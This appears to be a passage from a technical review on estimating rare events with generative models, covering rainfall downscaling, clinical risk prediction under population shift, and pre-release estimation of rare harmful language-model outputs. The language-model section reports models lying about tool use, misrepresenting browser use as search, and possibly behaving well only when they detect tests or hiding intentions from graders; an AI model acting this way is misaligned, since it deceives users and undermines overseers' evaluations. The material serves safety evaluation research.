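| Diffusion (correction) | 6.5 | −5.3 |
| Flow matching, Gaussian base | 21.5 | −6.8 |
| Flow matching, t base | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| Flow matching, t base (correction) | 8.1 | −6.8 |

The best and worst generative models for the wettest day were both flow-matching models that differed only in their base distribution, which was heavy-tailed in the best and Gaussian in the worst. A heavy-tailed base was not enough to reproduce the projected change, because the correction version also had one and underestimated the increase by as much as the Gaussian version. The two GANs had similar errors for the wettest day, but only the first reproduced the projected change.

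That GAN would be a poor choice for estimating the uncertainty of a single day's rain, because its samples for a given day were almost identical. Most of the diffusion and flow-matching models produced a realistic spread. A planner studying long-term changes in extremes and a forecaster estimating the range of possible rainfall tomorrow could therefore reasonably choose different models.

Distribution shift only partly explains the underestimated changes. Five of the eight models underestimated the increase in extreme rain by at least 10 percentage points even on the simulation that supplied the training data. Their training data included nearly all of that simulated future, yet they had not learned how extreme rain responds to warming.

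Flow matching can generate too much extreme rain or too little. In New Zealand, the version with a Gaussian base generated too many days with more than 100 mm of rain. The models learned the logarithm of rainfall, and converting back can turn a light tail into a heavy one, so the Lipschitz limit does not apply to the rainfall itself. *Flow Matching for Convective-Scale Precipitation Downscaling* (Wetherell, 2026) found that a flow-matching model for Singapore generated too little extreme rain, though it reproduced the spatial structure of the rain better than a diffusion model did.

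The largest of these comparisons also found no single best family. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 40 versions of models from 13 institutions on the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. The organisers withheld the test results from participants, which made it harder to tune a model to the test. Generative models were generally better than single-prediction models for rainfall, with a smaller advantage for temperature. The ten best models for rainfall included a GAN, a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, but another diffusion model was among the bottom twenty.

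The period covered by the training data mattered more for projecting change. One set of models was trained only on 1961–1980, and another was also trained on a simulation of 2080–2099. Both predicted the change by 2041–2060, a period in neither training set. The correct warming of the hottest day of the year was 2.3 °C in the Alps and New Zealand and 2.7 °C in southern Africa. Nearly all the models trained only on the past predicted less, typically 1.5–2.0 °C. Most of the models also trained on the future simulation came within 0.1–0.3 °C of the correct regional average.

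Every model trained only on the past also substantially underestimated the increase in rainfall on the wettest day, which should have been 7% in the Alps and 18% in the other two regions. The longer training set had twice as many years, so some of the improvement in the temperature projections may come from having more data. But a lack of data alone would not explain why nearly all the models erred in the same direction.

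## Do generative models predict individual risk better in new populations?

A patient's risk estimate usually comes from a model trained on other patients, often at another hospital or in another country. Some generative models rank people by risk almost as well in a new population as in the one they were trained on. On image and text benchmarks, they can also be more robust to distribution shift than ordinary classifiers. There is much less evidence that their predicted probabilities stay correct, and those probabilities often need adjusting with local data.

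### Two ways to calculate a person's risk

Let *y* be an outcome, such as having a disease, and let *x* be a person's features, such as test results. A discriminative model learns *p*(*y* | *x*) directly. A generative classifier learns how the features are distributed for each outcome, *p*(*x* | *y*), and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

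The base rate *p*(*y*) is a separate term, so a user can replace it when the disease is rarer or more common in the new population. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

$$\text{odds given the features}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{disease})}{p(x\mid \text{no disease})}\times\text{base-rate odds}$$

Suppose that 10% of the training population had the disease and that the model estimates a patient's risk at 30%. The patient's odds are 0.43 and the base-rate odds are 0.11, so the patient's features are 3.86 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. In a population where only 2% have the disease, the base-rate odds are 0.020, and a patient with the same features has odds of 0.079, or a risk of about 7.3%.

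The same correction works for a discriminative model with accurate probabilities, because dividing its odds by the old base-rate odds gives the same ratio of 3.86. A generative classifier therefore has no advantage over such a model if only the base rate changes.

The correction assumes a label shift, in which the features of people with the disease and of people without it have not changed. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) links this assumption to whether the features are causes or effects of the disease. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms and test results, so these may stay the same within each group even if the disease becomes rarer. In prognosis, features such as age and smoking help cause later disease. A different mix of people is then a covariate shift, and the correction introduces an error.

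For example, suppose smokers have a 30% risk of a disease and non-smokers a 1% risk. If 31% of people smoke, 10% of the population will get the disease, and if 3.4% smoke, 2% will. A smoker's risk is 30% in both populations, but the correction would reduce the estimate for the second to 7.3%.

The model does rank people less accurately in the second population. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections), which is the chance that someone who gets the disease has a higher predicted risk than someone who does not, counting ties as half. It falls from 0.84 to 0.75 because smokers make up 93% of the cases in the first population but only 52% in the second. A model's AUC can therefore be lower in a new population even when its predicted probabilities are exactly correct.

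### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

Discriminative models often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. A model that detects tumours might rely on how one hospital stains its tissue slides. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested whether generative classifiers are less likely to learn shortcuts.

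For images, they trained diffusion models that receive the class as input. To classify an image, they added noise to it, measured how accurately the model removed the noise under each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest average error. For text, they trained an autoregressive model on sequences that began with a token for the class, then chose the class that made the text most probable. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without the shifted data.

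The five benchmarks contain different shifts:

- **Waterbirds:** the background, water or land, usually matches the type of bird, but not always.
- **CelebA:** the task is to recognise blond hair, and the training data contain very few blond men.
- **Camelyon:** the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another.
- **FMoW:** the satellite images in the test come from a later period, and the score is for the region with the lowest accuracy.
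- **CivilComments:** the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are a misleading clue.

In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the worst-scoring group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. "Best discriminative" is the best of four methods, three of which are designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Standard discriminative, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
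|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy under every shift, but their margin ranged from 46.5 percentage points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, they were 3.3 points more accurate for the worst group but nearly 11 points less accurate on familiar data.

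Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that generative classifiers do better because they have to model the whole input, so they keep learning about other features even after finding a shortcut. Once a discriminative model can classify most examples with a shortcut, its loss on them is close to zero and it learns little more from them. Consistent with this, the training signal from typical CivilComments examples soon vanished for the discriminative model but not for the generative one. Larger discriminative models did no better on Waterbirds. Training a classifier to predict the text as well as the class did not help on CivilComments either, so the benefit seems to require learning the features separately for each class.

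A simulation suggests when the generative approach should do better. The data had one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many features of pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the shortcut until it had thousands. But when the reliable feature was made four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both familiar and shifted data. Even then, the reliable feature alone could classify about 95% of cases correctly, and few medical predictors are that good. The generative approach also did worse when the irrelevant features contained little noise. It may therefore help less in predicting disease than in recognising birds.

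A diffusion classifier also has to run its network many times for every possible class, and Li, Kumar and Pathak call the amount of computation this currently takes impractically high. They also do not know how to combine generative classifiers with some common training techniques, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples.

A model's probabilities can still be wrong even if its accuracy is higher under a shift. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, whereas a risk estimate depends on the exact ratio between the likelihoods. An error of 5 nats in the difference between two log-likelihoods can multiply the odds by about 150, which turns a 30% risk into 98%. The log-likelihood of even a small image can be thousands of nats, so a tiny relative error can have this effect. Diffusion classifiers add another source of error because they use the noise-removal error as an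 approximation of the log-likelihood.

### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

Generative models of disease histories, by contrast, predict future diagnoses from past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word, so they learn *p*(outcome | history) directly. They can generate a patient's entire future medical history, but the argument about shortcuts does not apply to them, and their base rates are not a separate term that a user can replace.

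The best-known example is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research study of British volunteers. The input is a person's diagnoses and the age at each one, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The output is a daily rate λ for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. If the rate stays constant, the probability of a given event within *t* days is

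$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

To simulate a future, the model draws a random waiting time for every possible event, adds the event with the shortest waiting time to the history, and repeats.

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80 without changing its parameters. They used records up to the start of 2016 to predict diagnoses in 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a test of the same design on UK Biobank. The drop is small, especially since the Danish data did not include body mass, smoking or drinking. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.76 in Britain, but that figure is for the next recorded diagnosis, which often follows soon after a related one and is easier to predict.

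The AUC does not measure whether the predicted rates are correct. Among UK Biobank participants held back from training, the predicted rates closely matched the observed rates within five-year age bands. Simulations that started at age 60 also reproduced the prevalence of diseases at ages 70 to 75. Predictions for individuals were much less precise. In the first simulated year, the model correctly predicted about 17% of diagnoses, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex.

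A model that is well calibrated within UK Biobank may not be well calibrated elsewhere, because the held-out participants were subject to the same selection biases as the rest of the study. They are wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. They also had to be alive to join, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and the model underestimates mortality at those earlier ages.

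Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how the study collected its data. Some participants' hospital records were missing. For people whose history already includes a hospital record, the model predicts other diseases that appear only in hospital records at ten times the rate, on average. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part reflects the missing data. The Danish histories came from a national hospital register, so the model could overestimate some risks in Denmark and still rank people well by risk.

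In *From Data to Diagnosis*, a post for VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, the statistician Mark van de Wiel objects that Delphi-2M does not give the uncertainty of each prediction. A predicted risk expresses uncertainty about whether a person will fall ill, but not about whether the risk itself is right. Van de Wiel considers the model more useful to insurers and health planners, who can average over many people. Averaging reduces random errors but not bias from the training population, so planners need good calibration at least as much as doctors do.

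### Retraining on American records

Two studies from 2026 retrained Delphi's design on American data. They test how well the approach transfers, but not whether Delphi-2M's original parameters do.

*DT-Transformer* (Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues, 2026) trained a version on 1.7 million patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 11 hospitals. The median AUC was 0.87 for predicting the next diagnosis, but 0.71 for predicting diagnoses in 2024 from records up to the end of 2022. Much of this drop probably comes from predicting further ahead, because the AUC also fell as forecasts got longer for held-out patients from the original period. For deaths in 2024, the model's AUC of 0.69 was lower than the 0.72 from age and sex alone. Its predicted disease rates followed the observed rates across several orders of magnitude, but on such a wide scale even a twofold error can look small.

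*Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, ReClaim, on insurance claims from 2008–2022 and compared it with LightGBM, a discriminative method that combines many decision trees, and with a version of Delphi trained on the same claims. The table gives the average AUC across more than 1,000 diseases.

| Test data | ReClaim | Delphi, retrained | LightGBM |
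|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, 2008–2022 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Claims, from 2023 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Stanford hospital records | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Yale hospital records | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

LightGBM did no better than guessing on the later claims, while both generative models still did somewhat better. But LightGBM was trained on a sample of 5 million people, using only counts of each medical code and not the order of events. ReClaim was trained on 118 million records and then trained further to predict new diseases. Before that further training, its AUC on the 2008–2022 claims was 0.62, lower than LightGBM's. The comparison therefore does not show that learning to generate histories is enough to make a better risk model.

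The hospital tests also show why the AUC is a poor guide to calibration. Diseases were on average 2.95 times as common in the Stanford data as in the claims data, and 1.49 times as common in the Yale data. Yet ReClaim's AUC fell by only 3 percentage points at Stanford and 6 at Yale. A model that kept predicting the average risks from the claims data would underestimate the risks at Stanford by about two thirds, however well it ranked the patients.

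Evidence from medical use is even scarcer. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that simulate how patients' conditions change, and found that most studies used past data, covered one narrow task or tested models not yet used in the clinic.

### Recalibration with local data

Dividing everyone's predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk. Recalibration corrects such errors using patients from the new population whose outcomes are known. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

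$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the original predictions are calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A slope *b* above 1 means the predictions are too close together, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The base-rate correction is a special case in which *b* is 1 and *a* is the logarithm of the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, or −1.69 in the earlier example. Recalibration estimates *a* and *b* from local outcomes, so it does not need to assume that only the base rate has changed. If *b* is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same.

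*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) used a random forest, another method based on decision trees, to predict which patients with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. The proportion who developed it differed by 32.8 percentage points between the training data and a later group of patients. In the later group, the AUC held up, but the calibration slope was 2.06. If *a* were zero, a predicted risk of 30% would correspond to an actual risk of 15%, and a predicted risk of 70% to an actual risk of 85%.

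Half of the later patients were used for recalibration and the other half for testing. After Platt scaling, the slope was statistically compatible with 1. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases, gave a slope of 0.14, so its predictions were far too extreme. With only 205 patients for recalibration, the more flexible method probably fitted chance patterns.

A recalibrated model needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it. *Construction and Validation of a TyG-ALT-Based Diagnostic Risk-Stratification Model* recalibrated a liver-disease model for 116 patients, which changed the calibration slope from 1.448 to exactly 1 and the intercept from −0.338 to exactly 0. Logistic recalibration always produces these values on the patients used to fit it, so they don't show that the model will be calibrated for other patients.

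A model can rank patients by risk better than other models without giving better-calibrated probabilities after recalibration. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer separated high-risk from low-risk cancer patients better than logistic regression and a decision-tree method did, but all three were about equally well calibrated after Platt scaling.

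Rare outcomes slow recalibration, just as they slow the detection of a shift. With 20 cases among 1,000 patients, the standard error of the estimated average risk is 22% of the estimate, and estimating the calibration slope or checking subgroups takes even more data.

Like an occurrence ratio, a single correction can also leave errors that cancel out across groups. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a model separately on patients like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, on the original patients and treat new patients as unfamiliar if it reconstructs their data poorly. When they applied this method to deaths after heart-valve procedures in the Netherlands, overall results were sometimes acceptable even though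 predictions for particular groups were poor. They advise recalibrating the model if only its probabilities are wrong for such a group, and retraining it if the problem extends beyond the probabilities.

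## Can the rate of rare harmful outputs from a language model be estimated before release?

Before releasing a language model, developers can usually estimate the rates of fairly common kinds of misbehaviour to within a factor of two. Methods also exist for outputs as rare as one in a million, but researchers have tested them mostly on very small models or against samples too small to confirm the estimates.

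The earlier examples used a generative model to estimate an outside risk, such as a flood or an illness, but here the risk comes from the model's own outputs. If the test reproduces the settings and tools of the released product, samples from the model come from the same distribution as the outputs users will receive for the same prompts. This removes the error from a badly fitted model, but the estimate can still be wrong if there are too few samples or if what users ask changes.

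### Small rates at large scale

If *n* independent queries each have an average probability *r* of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a language model produces a harmful output for one in a million queries on average, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. At ten times that rate, the chance is 99.995%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models answer billions of queries a day. At a rate of one in a million, a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs each day.

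The rate depends on both the model and its users:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\,p(x)\,]$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model's response to a fixed query *x* is harmful, and *D* is the distribution of queries that users send. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output and all others have none. The overall rate is one in a million. If users start sending these risky queries ten times as often, the rate rises tenfold even though the model has not changed.

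Testing each query once reveals little about *p*(*x*). Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five safety-trained models. They first generated one output per request by always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 random outputs per request. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful output.

| Model | One output | 10,000 outputs |
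|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column even if only one of its 10,000 outputs was harmful, so these models may still refuse nearly every time. Another language model judged the outputs, and its mistakes matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs would put 63% of requests in the last column even if every output were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on that model's outputs.

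### Importance sampling for a fixed query

As with other rare events, a small ordinary sample will usually contain no harmful output. Importance sampling instead draws outputs from a modified version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, and then corrects for the modification:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The *k* outputs *yᵢ* come from the modified version, which assigns each one probability *g*. The original model assigns it probability *m*, and *h* is 1 if the judge classifies the output as harmful and 0 otherwise. The same reweighting can correct a risk estimate for a known shift. It suits language models because both probabilities can be computed exactly when the models are autoregressive.

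For example, suppose the modified version produces a harmful output 20% of the time, and each of these outputs is 2,000 times as likely under the modified version as under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful outputs, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 10,000 for the original model.

Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked on small sets of harmless queries, where it estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts.

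The evidence is weaker at the lowest probabilities. The benchmark used 10,000 ordinary samples per query. If a query's true probability of producing a harmful output is 10⁻⁴, those samples contain one harmful output on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out queries with none, so the benchmark figures for the remaining queries at that probability would average about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is therefore most informative for probabilities of 10⁻³ or more, and it cannot confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴.

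Importance sampling can also miss harmful outputs that the modified version rarely produces. If half of the original model's harmful probability lies in outputs that the modified version generates once in 100,000 tries, 500 samples will almost certainly miss them, and the estimate will be about half the true value. Estimates from many sets of 500 samples would still average to the true value, because the few sets that include such an output give estimates that are far too high.

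In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri avoid these weights by blending a model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measuring the rate of harmful outputs in blends where they are common. They then extend a straight line through the logarithms of these rates to estimate the rate for the original model. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to separate queries that produced a harmful output within 100,000 tries from queries that did not. But this test, like an AUC in medicine, measures how well the method ranks queries, not how accurate its estimated rates are. The method also beat importance sampling, though the version they tested lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

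Even an accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the risk of a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. The riskiest rewording of one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful output from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15%. The riskiest rewording of another raised Llama-3.1-8B's from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Typical changes are smaller, but a test with a single wording could miss most of the risk.

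### Rare inputs to small models

When the inputs vary too, researchers need a case with a known answer to test their estimates against. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) created one with transformers of one, two and four layers. These models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton specified eight input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a model would output a particular harmless token.

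Each model was run on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities of output tokens, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were selected. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate, too few to estimate such small probabilities by ordinary sampling.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that make the chosen token likelier. The other two used activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal activity or output scores. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

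With true probability *p* and estimate *p̂*, the error score was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives the average over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
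| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, dependent tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. A method would score 1.48 if every estimate were 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also object that these scores include a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

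Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A language model could likewise have a rare failure that no search finds. However, quadratic logit decomposition, an activation extrapolation method, stopped improving as samples were added because the two parts it treats as independent are not really independent.

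Parulekar and Liu replace the independence assumption with a chain of more common events. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine successive thresholds, the probability of passing all nine is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer who wants to avoid missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it.

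### From a small sample of queries to a large one

A larger deployment will include riskier queries than a small test, even if users keep asking the same kinds of things. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample. They convert each query's probability *p* of producing the behaviour into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

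Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Let *pₙ* be the probability that one query in *n* exceeds. The straight line then implies

$$-\log p_n=C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger *n*.

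For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably miss the behaviour, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces it about one time in ten.

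Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 queries. In tests involving dangerous chemical and biological information, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores were too low 72% of the time.

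The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or about fiftyfold. Since 72% were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these errors may not matter in practice, because some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. In most tests, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes much less compute than estimating the probability of any harmful output. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for the broader estimate.

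Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line may reflect how much the queries in a dataset vary, more than how a model's outputs vary. If so, a developer would have to refit the line for a different group of users.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk of unseen queries, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. They report accurate predictions, but they split the requests at random, so nearly every original request probably had rewordings in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting the risk of new topics. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that this kind of forecast is more accurate, but it also splits its tasks at random.

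### Forecasts checked against real use

In June 2026, OpenAI published a more direct test, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compared forecasts with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the current model's last reply and generated a new one with its unreleased successor. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model.

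OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts for three releases. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
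| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. All five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

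The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues emphasise that the forecasts were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison has the same bias as the forecaster's dilemma, because selecting categories that changed a lot puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate in only three of the other nine categories.

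The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. It got the direction right in 20 of 27 comparisons, compared with 16 for OpenAI's usual tests on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

The team registered its forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after release, but before looking at the outcomes. The table contains the revised forecasts. Agreement between forecast and outcome also doesn't validate the grader, because any consistent grading mistake affects both figures.

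To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The users' messages then matched real use, so the remaining differences came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Imperfect simulation therefore caused more error than the change in conversations between releases. This may not hold for a model with major new abilities, which people could use differently.

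Predicting from older public conversations is a harder test of how accurate estimates remain when the users change. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat to predict rates of misaligned behaviour in five recent models. Researchers collected WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to earlier models. For the five recent models, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

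OpenAI now reports pre-release estimates from realistic conversations in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. However, it says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, which would combine their approach with importance sampling.

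### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The methods cover different kinds of shift:

| Method | More queries of the same kind | Different users or uses | Adaptive attackers | Different behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling for fixed queries | Yes | Only with new queries | No | No |
| Estimation over specified inputs | Yes | If the inputs cover them | Only with very broad inputs | Only with very broad inputs |
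| Extrapolation from the riskiest queries | Yes, tested up to about 1,000 times as many | No | No | No |
| Replayed conversations | Yes, for rates above 1 in 200,000 | Partly | No | Partly |

Attackers can make an average rate almost irrelevant. In the earlier example, only one query in 10,000 was risky and the overall rate was one in a million. Someone who finds that query and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful output. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and suggest updating the forecasts with live queries after release.

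A model might also behave well only when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the rate of catastrophic outputs over a distribution broad enough to include any input that could occur in deployment. If this distribution gives every input at least one millionth of its probability in deployment, the deployment rate can be at most a million times the estimated rate. Ruling out a deployment rate above 0.1% then requires showing that the estimated rate is below 10⁻⁹. That is at the limit of what they tested on their tiny models, and long conversations would require far smaller probabilities.

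Replaying real conversations makes the test harder for the model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99–100% of traditional evaluations as tests. Reasoning about oversight was also rare in both real and simulated conversations. These results make it less likely that GPT-5.2 behaved better in the simulation because it recognised a test. However, the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning and could miss a model that hides its intentions.

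Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on outside systems. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original files and records of past tool use. Another model then tried to tell real work from simulated work and did no better than guessing.

New uses can still reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, so the company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

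## Which design changes make tail estimates more reliable?

Several design changes improve tail estimates when the distribution stays the same, but none removes the error caused by a distribution shift. The most useful changes add information that the training data lack, such as a mathematical form for the tail or a physical simulator, so the estimates depend on whether that information is right.

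### Heavy-tailed noise

The most direct way to address the Lipschitz limit is to replace the Gaussian base distribution with a heavy-tailed one. This adds an assumption about the tail index, which is the power *s* when the probability of a value above *x* falls like *x*⁻ˢ. A smaller index means a heavier tail. A Lipschitz map of noise with a tail index of 3 cannot produce data with an index of 2. Noise with a heavier tail than the data avoids this limit, but the network must then learn to compress the extremes of the noise from few extreme observations.

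Different variables in the same dataset can also have very different tail indices. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Gamage, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the index for daily river flow at 64 gauges in the Ohio River basin. The estimates ranged from 1.05 to 3.34, and 51 of them were below 2, which implies infinite variance.

Engelke and colleagues report that heavy-tailed inputs improve how GANs model the tails of individual variables and, to some extent, joint extremes. A heavy-tailed base distribution also greatly reduced the error of flow matching on New Zealand's wettest days. Designers can make the noise added at every step of a diffusion model heavy-tailed too, but the evidence for this change is weaker.

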